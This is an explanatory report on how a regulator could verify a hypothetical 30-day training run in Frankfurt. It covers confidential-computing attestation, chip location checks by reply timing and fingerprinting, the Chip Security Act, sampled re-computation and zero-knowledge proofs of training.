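Chantasantitam and colleagues tested their prototype on a server with an Intel processor using TDX and one H100. They trained GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, on a large collection of text from books. They also fine-tuned three newer models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, training them further on roughly 52,000 examples of instructions and answers.

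The baseline for each job is the same job run in a confidential virtual machine without PAL\*M, so the figures do not include the overhead of confidential computing itself. The table gives the added time as a share of each job's total running time.

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning the three newer models | 0.10% to 0.19% | 1.40% to 2.27% |
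| Testing those models on exam questions | 0.93% to 2.46% | 7.69% to 11.24% |
| Preparing text for training | 0.44% | 37.64% |
| Calculating statistics about a dataset | 0.021% | 42.50% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead for common operations as less than 11%, but two of their results are slightly higher, at 11.24% for one of the exam tests and 11.39% for a simulated chat session. The 42.5% figure understates the slowdown because it divides the added time by the running time with PAL\*M. The job took 332 minutes without PAL\*M and 577 minutes with it, an increase of about 74%.

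The percentages vary because hashing a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the job. Training GPT-2 took 43 milliseconds per record, so hashing added little. The statistics job took less than 4 milliseconds per record, so hashing took up much of its time. In one test, a different type of multiset hash cut the measurement overhead by about 47%.

Hashing would probably not be a serious obstacle for the Frankfurt run. Its 2.4 trillion tokens would make about 2.3 billion records of the length used in the GPT-2 test. At 2.4 milliseconds per record, a single process would need about 65 days to hash them all, but a thousand processes, one for each GPU, would need about an hour and a half.

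Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break security protocols. In this analysis, an attacker who controls the host's software and disks could not forge or replay an attestation without the verifier noticing. The analysis assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as specified, and it excludes side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing.

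### From one GPU to a thousand

Attested training on the scale of the Frankfurt run is mostly infeasible today. PAL\*M assumes the model fits into one GPU's memory, which was 94 gigabytes in the test. A 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, and training needs several times as much memory for intermediate results.

The multiset hash would extend easily to many machines. If one machine reads the records with hashes 7 and 12 and another reads the record with hash 30, the regulator can multiply their results and get 96. But the regulator would also have to check that the machines exchanged their intermediate results correctly and that no machine was corrupt. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this for future work.

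Confidential mode also slows training down, even without PAL\*M. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on. With it on, one training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or about 13% longer. For a model of a different design, the increase was 11%.

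The GPUs calculated as fast as before, and the delay came entirely from encrypting the data they sent each other. The slowdown therefore depends on how a developer trains. When Asad and Grunseid used 8-bit numbers to speed up the calculations, communication took up a larger share of each step and the slowdown rose to 24%. Running a finished model was only about 1% to 3% slower if the software was well configured.

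A slowdown of 10% to 13% would extend the 30-day Frankfurt run by three or four days. The actual slowdown would probably be greater, because the firm uses 125 machines and Asad and Grunseid tested only one. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Confidential mode blocks this on the system they tested, so the data has to go through the processors instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training, or how much attestation itself does.

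NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection from a single server to a rack of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA describes it as the first trusted execution environment (a hardware-protected area for running programs) to cover a whole rack. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported in June 2026 that the system was going into full production. A training run with 1,000 GPUs would still need 14 racks. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, lists a talk on NVIDIA's solution for several machines and describes the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

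Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported the system's first results on a standard training benchmark in November. The benchmark measures how quickly a system trains a model to a set level of accuracy, but it does not measure how much confidential mode would slow that training.

Many data centres will keep older GPUs without a confidential mode for years. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes letting these chips do the heavy calculations while a small protected program on the processor repeats a random sample of their work. The design is for training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person.

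### Attesting tests of a finished model

Attestation is easier to use for testing a model than for training one, because a test takes less computation and often fits on one machine. It would suit a test of whether someone can extract personal data from a model, a question the ICO raised. The Frankfurt firm may not want to give the regulator its weights, and the regulator may not want to reveal its test questions, since the firm could train the model to pass them.

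*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which the developer and the auditor each check the attestation of a protected virtual machine, then send it their encrypted files. The machine runs the test and signs a statement linking hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score. The statement goes into a transparency log. People who later use the model in another protected machine can check that it is the one that received the score.

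Schnabl and colleagues tested a language model with 8 billion parameters on three sets of 500 prompts. They ran it on a CPU inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's protected virtual machines. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it scored 51.4% on one knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A regulator who tested a compressed model could reach the wrong conclusion about the model people use. The prototype can attest how the compressed model was made, but not that it behaves like the uncompressed one.

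The protected machine cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 2.2 times as much as the same type of processor without protection and about 48 times as much as the $0.12 that Schnabl and colleagues give for a GPU. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the unprotected processor. They expected a version on GPUs with a confidential mode to reduce the overhead to about five times. Asad and Grunseid's more recent measurements suggest that it could now be much lower.

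### What a valid attestation leaves open

A matching hash shows that a job read a particular dataset, but not that the firm had the right to use it. If the hospitals' files included 500 patients who had withdrawn their consent, the hash would still match.

The firm's description of the data may be wrong too. It could attest the hash of a dataset it calls "licensed medical text" but that contains stolen files. The hospitals can prevent this for their own files by hashing them before delivery and giving the hashes to the regulator. For text a developer has collected from the web, usually nobody outside the company could supply a reference value.

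An attestation also covers only the virtual machine that produced it. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine with a different program, and neither machine could detect the other. The Frankfurt firm could therefore hand over perfect attestations for its declared job and none for the hidden job that used 72,000 chip-hours. Confidential computing could even make the hidden job harder to find, because it prevents the host from looking inside. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the usual tools for recording detailed GPU activity.

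Attestation does not establish location either. The sample GPU record in Intel's documentation lists the chip's model, unique identity, and driver and firmware versions, but has no location field, so the same chip could produce the same record in Frankfurt or Singapore. A regulator could look up the chip's identity in delivery records, but the chip may have moved since delivery.

Someone with physical control of the machine may be able to forge attestations, so the regulator has to assess the building's security separately, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains.

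Evidence can also lose value after the training run. If researchers discover in December that the firmware the machines used in June had a serious flaw, an attestation from June becomes less convincing, even though its signature is still valid. The regulator would have to find out whether anyone could have known about the flaw and exploited it in June.

### Whose keys the regulator has to trust

Attestation has made some progress towards an open format. RFC 9334 works with any type of processor, and an IETF page explains how anyone can download NVIDIA's reference values in either of two published formats. One of them, CoRIM, is unfinished. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company's network devices follow a draft version of it and may change when the specification is final.

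A regulator could also choose much of the content by deciding which training programs and firmware versions to accept and by requiring a hash of every dataset. With PAL\*M, measuring a further property takes only another script. But the regulator cannot obtain facts that the hardware does not measure, such as location, just by requiring them.

Attestation still leaves the regulator dependent on vendors' keys. For the Frankfurt run, the regulator would have to trust both Intel and NVIDIA. Neither company's signature can be used to check the other's, because Intel's covers the processor and its virtual machine while NVIDIA's covers the GPU. According to Gloria Z, anyone with access to a chip maker's keys could in principle produce valid attestations for software that never ran. She considers this reliance on chip makers the biggest unsolved question about the technology.

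NVIDIA also supplies most of what a verifier needs. Its *Architecture Overview* describes three online services: one provides the reference values, one compares the evidence with them, and one reports whether the certificates behind the reference values are still valid. If the comparison service is unavailable, Intel's service cannot issue a combined token. A regulator can run the comparison on its own computers, but it still has to get the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA collects the internet address and the GPU's unique identity when someone uses its attestation service, so it could learn which chips a regulator was checking.

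This is still better than relying on the host's word, because a chip maker usually has less reason to lie about one customer's training run than the customer or its host does. That advantage disappears if the host designs the protected hardware itself. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, Amazon both runs the cloud and holds the keys used to attest to the result.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the model and the test questions. A regulator might accept that trade-off for a test that takes a few hours, but repeating the Frankfurt run on a second maker's chips would take roughly another 720,000 chip-hours.

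The regulator could also limit which chips it accepts evidence from. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can store the keys of individual devices instead of trusting every device that a manufacturer vouches for. An inspector could record the identities of the 1,000 GPUs in Frankfurt before the run, and the regulator could then reject evidence from any other chip. The regulator would still have to trust that NVIDIA built those GPUs correctly and kept no copies of their keys.

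More open hardware could reduce that reliance. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security components of chips, so outside experts can inspect them. Gloria Z reports that some of these designs are already in commercial products, but that manufacturing remains hard to check. Researchers have also proposed identifying a chip by its tiny physical irregularities instead of a key that the maker installs, and building processors whose only task is to guarantee what an AI chip does.

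## Measuring where the chips are

Attestation identifies a chip but does not locate it. A regulator can estimate where the chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals have a top speed, so a fast reply must come from nearby, whatever the host claims.

### From reply time to distance

The regulator, or someone it trusts, sets up a server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends a message to the chip and measures the time until the answer arrives. Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about 200,000 km/s, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In a round trip of t seconds, a signal can cover at most t × 200,000 km, and half of that is the outward journey:

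r = ½ × t × 200,000 km/s

Here r is the greatest possible distance between the landmark and the machine that answered. A reply after 0.79 milliseconds gives ½ × 0.00079 × 200,000, or 79 km, and each additional millisecond adds 100 km. The machine is usually closer than this limit, because cables take detours and equipment along the route takes time to pass messages on.

The formula assumes that the whole route is fibre. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster, so if the host could build a radio link, the regulator should allow for a distance of just under 120 km for the same reply time.

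The reply time to one landmark places the machine somewhere inside a circle, and the reply time to a second can rule out most of that circle. Suppose a server in Paris gets a reply from the Frankfurt machine in 5 milliseconds, and a server in Berlin gets one in 4.5. The machine must be within 500 km of Paris and 450 km of Berlin. The two cities are about 880 km apart, so the circles overlap only in a lens-shaped area about 70 km wide and 360 km long, which includes Frankfurt. Timing from a third server, in Hamburg, could rule out the southern end. Replies would take longer on a real network, so the remaining area would be larger.

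The host can make a machine seem further away by delaying its replies. A delay of 10 milliseconds adds 1,000 km to the radius of every circle, and the regulator could no longer tell Frankfurt from Rome. But the host cannot make a reply arrive sooner than physics allows. Singapore is more than 10,000 km from Frankfurt, so a round trip from a landmark in Frankfurt to a machine there would take at least 100 milliseconds.

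A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a machine is near the landmark. A rule based on this method has to require hosts to show that their chips are somewhere permitted, because a slow reply can never show that a chip is outside a forbidden country.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn that an operator with unusually fast private cables could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works against location estimates based on typical internet delays, which are well above the physical minimum, but not against estimates based on the minimum itself.

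### Tests on rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented GPUs with only an ordinary tenant's access. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world, to locate a machine with a B200 GPU. The machine did not answer pings (short messages sent only to time the reply), so the devices timed a connection to an open port on it instead.

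Of the 169 devices that got a reply, one had a distant registered location but reported a time of less than a millisecond. That is physically impossible, so the registered location was probably wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded the reading. The other 168 readings were compatible with the host's claimed site and ruled out all 11 decoys, other places where the machine might have been.

| Rented machine | Usable landmarks | Smallest circle (radius) | Result | Decoys rejected |
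|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100, an older chip | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continental scale only | 9 of 11 |

The 44 km figure seems to be the distance between the best estimate and the claimed site, not a guaranteed limit. The V100 result is less exact because the nearest landmark was further away. A 44 km margin around Frankfurt would stay well inside Germany, but a 270 km margin would just reach Switzerland, which is outside the EU.

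In the Sofia run, the rented machine sent the messages and timed the landmarks' replies. The fastest reply took about 32 milliseconds, so the test could exclude New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay give the score as 9 of 11 decoys, although their list contains ten decoys and Sofia itself. They ruled out Reykjavik because the machine's internet address belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company and its traffic passed through a Cloudflare site in Sofia. This evidence is weaker than a timing limit, because a host could route traffic through Sofia from a machine elsewhere.

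A regulator should not accept timings that the machine collects itself. The host controls the machine's network connection and could answer the outgoing messages locally, which would make distant landmarks seem close.

### Tying the reply to one chip

In all three runs, the timing located the machine's network connection, not its GPU. A dishonest host could keep a cheap computer in Frankfurt to answer the messages while the GPUs trained the model in another country. The reply therefore has to contain something only the registered chip can produce, such as a signature made with its built-in key. The computer in Frankfurt would then have to forward each message to the real chip and wait for the signature, which would delay the reply.

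The regulator can detect shorter detours when the timing of honest replies varies less. Suppose honest replies from the Frankfurt chips take between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The regulator has to accept any reply that takes up to 3 milliseconds, or it would reject some honest ones. If the host's relay can otherwise match the fastest honest reply, the host has 2 milliseconds to spare, enough for a round trip to a chip another 200 km away.

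Some of the variation comes from the host's own software and network cards. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes bypassing these by building a 5G radio into the chip's package. In simulations with a low-latency form of 5G, the check caught every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it caught every reply only when the relay was 2,000 km long. The design needs new chips and a private 5G station at each data centre, so it could not help with H100s already in Frankfurt. The regulator would also have to trust the phone company that runs the station.

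Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its built-in key using laboratory tools such as an ion beam. A decoy with the key could then respond immediately in place of the missing chip. They propose identifying the chip instead by a fingerprint, a pattern in its behaviour caused by tiny manufacturing differences.

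Alpay and Alpay also tested a way to fingerprint a GPU by measuring how long each of its many small processors takes to read from memory. The pattern of timings hardly changed over six hours of heavy use. It distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but they were different models, with 170 and 188 processors, so counting the processors would have been enough. A regulator needs to distinguish one H100 from another, and for this Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

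Tee and Happel tested chips of the same model. Their program makes a GPU's processors race to increase a shared counter and records the values each one reads. Those values depend on the order the processors arrive in. The regulator sends a number, the seed, which determines which parts of each processor take part and how long they wait. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the host cannot reuse an old answer.

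Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered fingerprints and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from a pair of checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

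These results are promising, but 24 chips is a small sample. If the single-check accuracy stayed the same for the 1,000 Frankfurt chips, the regulator would misidentify about 12 of them. Accuracy would probably fall, because a larger group contains more chips that resemble each other. The test also matched each chip to the most similar registered chip, so it does not show whether the method would reject an unregistered one.

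Tee and Happel have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes or years of use. Registration could also be slow, because the regulator can use each seed only once. A daily check for five years would need about 1,825 seeds. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, registering one chip would take nearly 12 hours.

The greatest difficulty is combining a fingerprint with a distance limit. Alpay and Alpay argue that their fingerprint prevents relays, but they measured it separately from the network timing. A decoy in Frankfurt could therefore answer the timing messages while the registered GPU produced its fingerprint abroad. To prevent this, the fingerprint would also have to arrive within the time limit. But Tee and Happel's program takes 2.9 seconds to run, so a determined host that made it run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay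 of 2,900 km.

### Nvidia's tracking service

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a program on its servers, and the program reports to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to NVIDIA (2026). An Nvidia official had earlier said that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports.

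On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service at non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The service currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If the Frankfurt host is a European neocloud, it would have to take part.

Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained how it will check locations during US government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence supports the H100's generation, but offers cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine only for the two newer generations. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator controls the reporting program and can disable or remove it.

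A regulator that relied on this service would depend on Nvidia for the chips, the keys and the landmarks, and Nvidia earns its money from the hosts it would be checking. One of its customers, Megaspeed of Singapore, is under investigation over suspected chip diversion, which it denies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there, but a regulator would want to be able to repeat that count.

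CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that a trusted third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A European regulator could also run its own landmarks. Each would cost roughly $25,000 a year, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But the chips would have to accept the regulator's messages and sign the replies, which would probably require a firmware update from Nvidia.

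### Chips that do not answer

Delay measurements work only on chips that are switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that smugglers could divert chips during shipping or storage without the landmarks detecting it. A host can also refuse to run the software or blame a fault. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

Inspectors can be deceived too. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector could detect such a replica by asking someone to switch on the machine and having its chips sign a random number.

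Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests. The regulator picks chips by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby office, in the American case an embassy or consulate. If 50 of the 1,000 Frankfurt chips were missing, a request for 20 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of including at least one missing chip. Requests during a training run would disrupt it, because the firm would have to take machines out of service and might have to restart from a checkpoint.

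### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make location checks compulsory is an American bill, the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers from both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China and other restricted destinations.

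The House Rules Committee (2026) published a version in June as a proposed amendment. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

The mechanism does not have to measure location. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, lists on-site audits and legal attestations as alternatives to location trackers. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's March text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. A host that knew the date could bring chips back for the visit. Rehman also notes that the one-year deadline was 180 days in the original bill.

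Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December the bill had received the last approval it needed to be included in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the text or passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Eastland expects the Act to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

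Even if it becomes law, the Act may be of little use to a European privacy regulator. It seems to cover chips only when a company exports or transfers them, so it might not apply to the H100s already in Frankfurt. It also concerns diversion to restricted destinations, so the host would not necessarily break any American rule by moving the chips from Frankfurt to Zurich, outside the EU.

### The dispute over smuggling, cost and security

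Supporters of location checks argue that paperwork has failed to stop smuggling. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business over an alleged scheme to use false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators in such cases reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Regular location checks could alert investigators while the chips were still being installed.

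They would also be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, or 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". These figures leave out much of the cost of investigating chips that fail a check.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has since said that Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledged that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests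 for comment. But Nvidia has decided to require its own tracking service at foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible.

It is less clear whether tracking would catch capable smugglers. CSET supports it as a way to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that it has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia disputes the scale of the problem, describing known diversion as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

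The security objection is that governments or criminals could misuse a tracking feature. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies. According to Transformer, Nvidia fears that it will lose foreign customers' trust because of tracking, and critics warn that those customers could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, responds that the Act does not require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or a geofence, which would disable it outside a permitted area. Infobae likewise reports that the Act would only locate chips. Foster, however, plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would check its licence before connecting. Foreign customers might reasonably see location tracking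 as a first step towards remote control.

A chip can reply to a timing message without revealing anything about the data it is processing. A program that runs on every server and reports to an outside company is a greater risk, because attackers might exploit a flaw in it. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that others can inspect it. The hospitals could ask for an independent review before allowing the program on machines that process their patients' records.

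### What a chip's location leaves open

Even an exact location would not show what a chip was doing. The 1,000 registered chips could answer from Frankfurt while the firm trained its model on other chips in another country. The regulator would have to check that the chips that answered are the ones listed in the job's attestation records. It would also have to check locations at unpredictable times throughout the 30 days, since each reply shows only where a chip was at that moment.

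The patient records may be stored in another country. The regulator could time replies from the storage servers, but it cannot locate a copy on a disconnected disk.

A chip's location does not show who is using it, which is why the United States has a separate rule on remote access. A regulator could not tell from the chips' reply times whether an engineer had logged in from another continent, so it would still need the login records.

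A border can also be too close for the measurement to show which side the chips are on. For a rule that keeps training in the EU, Frankfurt is a fairly easy case, because the nearest Swiss territory is about 250 km away. A landmark in the city could rule out Switzerland if it got a reply in less than 2.5 milliseconds. In Singapore, a circle with a radius of 79 km, like the smallest one in the B200 test, would include parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is only about 25 km from central Singapore, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than a quarter of a millisecond. Where ordinary delays make that impossible, the regulator would have to send an inspector.

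## Re-running samples, cryptographic proofs and accounting for all the computing

A regulator that knows 1,000 chips were in Frankfurt throughout June still has to find out what they computed. It can repeat part of the declared training and compare the results with the firm's records, a method called re-computation. This tests only the jobs the firm has declared, so the regulator also has to account for the rest of the host's computing.

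### Repeating parts of a run

Anyone who has the weights from before a training step, the batch of data, the program and its settings can calculate the weights that the step should produce. A regulator can therefore check short segments of a 30-day run without repeating all of it.

Suppose the Frankfurt firm saves a checkpoint every six minutes, which divides the run into 7,200 segments. Every evening it hashes the day's checkpoints and its list of batches into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the regulator. The regulator picks some of the day's segments at random. For each one, the firm provides the starting checkpoint, the batches and the inclusion proofs. The regulator reruns the segment and compares the resulting weights with the ones the firm committed to.

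The firm must not know in advance which segments the verifier will draw, or it could compute those honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning experiments, therefore uses random numbers that do not exist until after the commitment. Once the verifier has drawn its segments, whoever ran the training can delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage. If the firm's model has 70 billion parameters, 7,200 copies of its weights would fill about a million gigabytes, but one day's copies would fill about 34,000.

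The chance of catching at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Here f is the share of segments that are false and k is the number the regulator draws. If 1% of the segments are false and the regulator draws 300, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the same formula to records of network traffic, where 3,200 draws would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that misreports one record in 1,000.

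In the Frankfurt run, 300 segments amount to 30,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the original work. One-minute segments would reduce this to 5,000 chip-hours, but the firm would have to save six times as many checkpoints.

Sampling is much weaker against a brief violation. If the firm trained on forbidden files during a single six-minute segment and falsified only that segment's record, 300 draws would have about a 4% chance of finding it. Repeating a segment also means processing the hospitals' records again, so the regulator's computers would need to be in the EU and at least as well protected as the firm's.

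### False records that survive a re-run

Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted it to rules on large training runs. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a training record that leads to each saved copy. A copy from an undeclared run would have no matching record.

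A dishonest developer might be able to construct a false record that passes a re-run. For example, it could choose the starting weights and the order of the data so that harmless text appears to produce a model it actually trained on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) makes this harder by having the developer commit to a random seed, a number that then determines the random choices in training. It also relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just read. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the batches in its record, the record is suspect. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

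The Frankfurt regulator could also use the memory test to look for forbidden data. If 500 patients had withdrawn their consent, the hospitals could supply their records, and the regulator could test whether any checkpoint predicted those records unusually well.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes how a supposed training program could overwrite the weights with finished values hidden in the data. A regulator who re-ran the program would get the same weights, so somebody also has to examine the code to detect the substitution.

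A developer could also join the records of two different runs. A random sample would probably miss the join, which would be the only false part. To catch it, the regulator would need a test that takes little computing and can be applied to every checkpoint, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of tests would rule out all false records. They also note that fixing a random data order in advance does not work when the model generates its own training data during training, as in much reinforcement learning.

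### Why an honest re-run can give a different result

GPUs round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would have no effect either. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into thousands of parts and may combine them in a different order each time.

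A regulator could allow for small differences. *SciCheck* divides the gap between the two sets of final weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. Rounding could explain a small ratio, but a large one suggests that the developer used other data, changed the calculation or never ran the segment. Any tolerance gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat, although Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

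The firm could instead make its training deterministic, so that it gives exactly the same result each time. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that this holds only on the same machine and software, and another GPU model may still produce different numbers. For an exact match, the regulator needs either H100s like the firm's or software that fixes the order of calculation on every type of chip.

Determinism also slows training. According to *DASH* (2026), it can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, though better scheduling makes one of the slowest parts of the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. The slowdown can be much smaller over a whole training job. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* puts it at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. Determinism is harder to achieve with larger models, because developers often split each layer across several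 chips. The deterministic settings now available for combining the chips' results reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%.

At least one leading developer has accepted the drawbacks of deterministic training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition of large models a "tractable engineering problem", although much of its evidence comes from running finished models. A regulator that wants exact re-runs would have to require determinism before training starts, because the firm cannot add it afterwards.

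Researchers have built re-computation systems for fine-tuning, which is a smaller job than full training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents one for customers who pay a company to fine-tune its secret model. The company commits to hashes of intermediate results, and the customer chooses which layers and steps to repeat inside protected hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a training overhead of 11% to 36% for a system of this design. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the system stored at least 179 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples. At that rate, the Frankfurt run's 2.3 billion records would produce about 200 million gigabytes, so a full training run would have to store far less per example.

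### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private information used in it. The Frankfurt firm could use one to prove that its committed program and data produced its model. The regulator could check the proof without seeing the patient records or the weights, and without needing a cluster of GPUs.

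To create a proof, software translates the calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct. A single multiplication and addition of the kind GPUs perform takes about 90 such equations, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and the example run performs around 10^24 operations. They cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that rate, proving the 30-day Frankfurt run on the same chips would take about 41,000 years. *OVIG* (2026) also finds that current proof systems require too much computing for routine training of large models.

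Existing proof systems avoid rounding by converting the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. One system can prove a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, but a full training run has far more steps, each processing much more data.

Under the June 2026 blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer would prove only samples of the work. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of each training step. During training, its GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step, and separate devices hash the data that passes between machines. An auditor later picks a step, and the developer repeats it and proves that the committed procedure produces the committed results and the recorded traffic.

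Most of the work in a step is multiplying large tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third table, C. With exact arithmetic, an auditor could check C with little computation by choosing a random list of numbers, r, and testing whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. With rounding, the two sides usually differ slightly even when C is correct, so the test would reject honest work. The blueprint therefore has the auditor pick 4,605 entries of C at random, and the proof recalculates each one. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most about 10^-20.

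The developer could also commit to a limit before training starts, for example 10^25 operations. Each proof would add the operations from the latest steps to a running total and fail if the total exceeded the limit. This would give auditors a figure they could check, in place of the developer's own estimate under the EU's rules.

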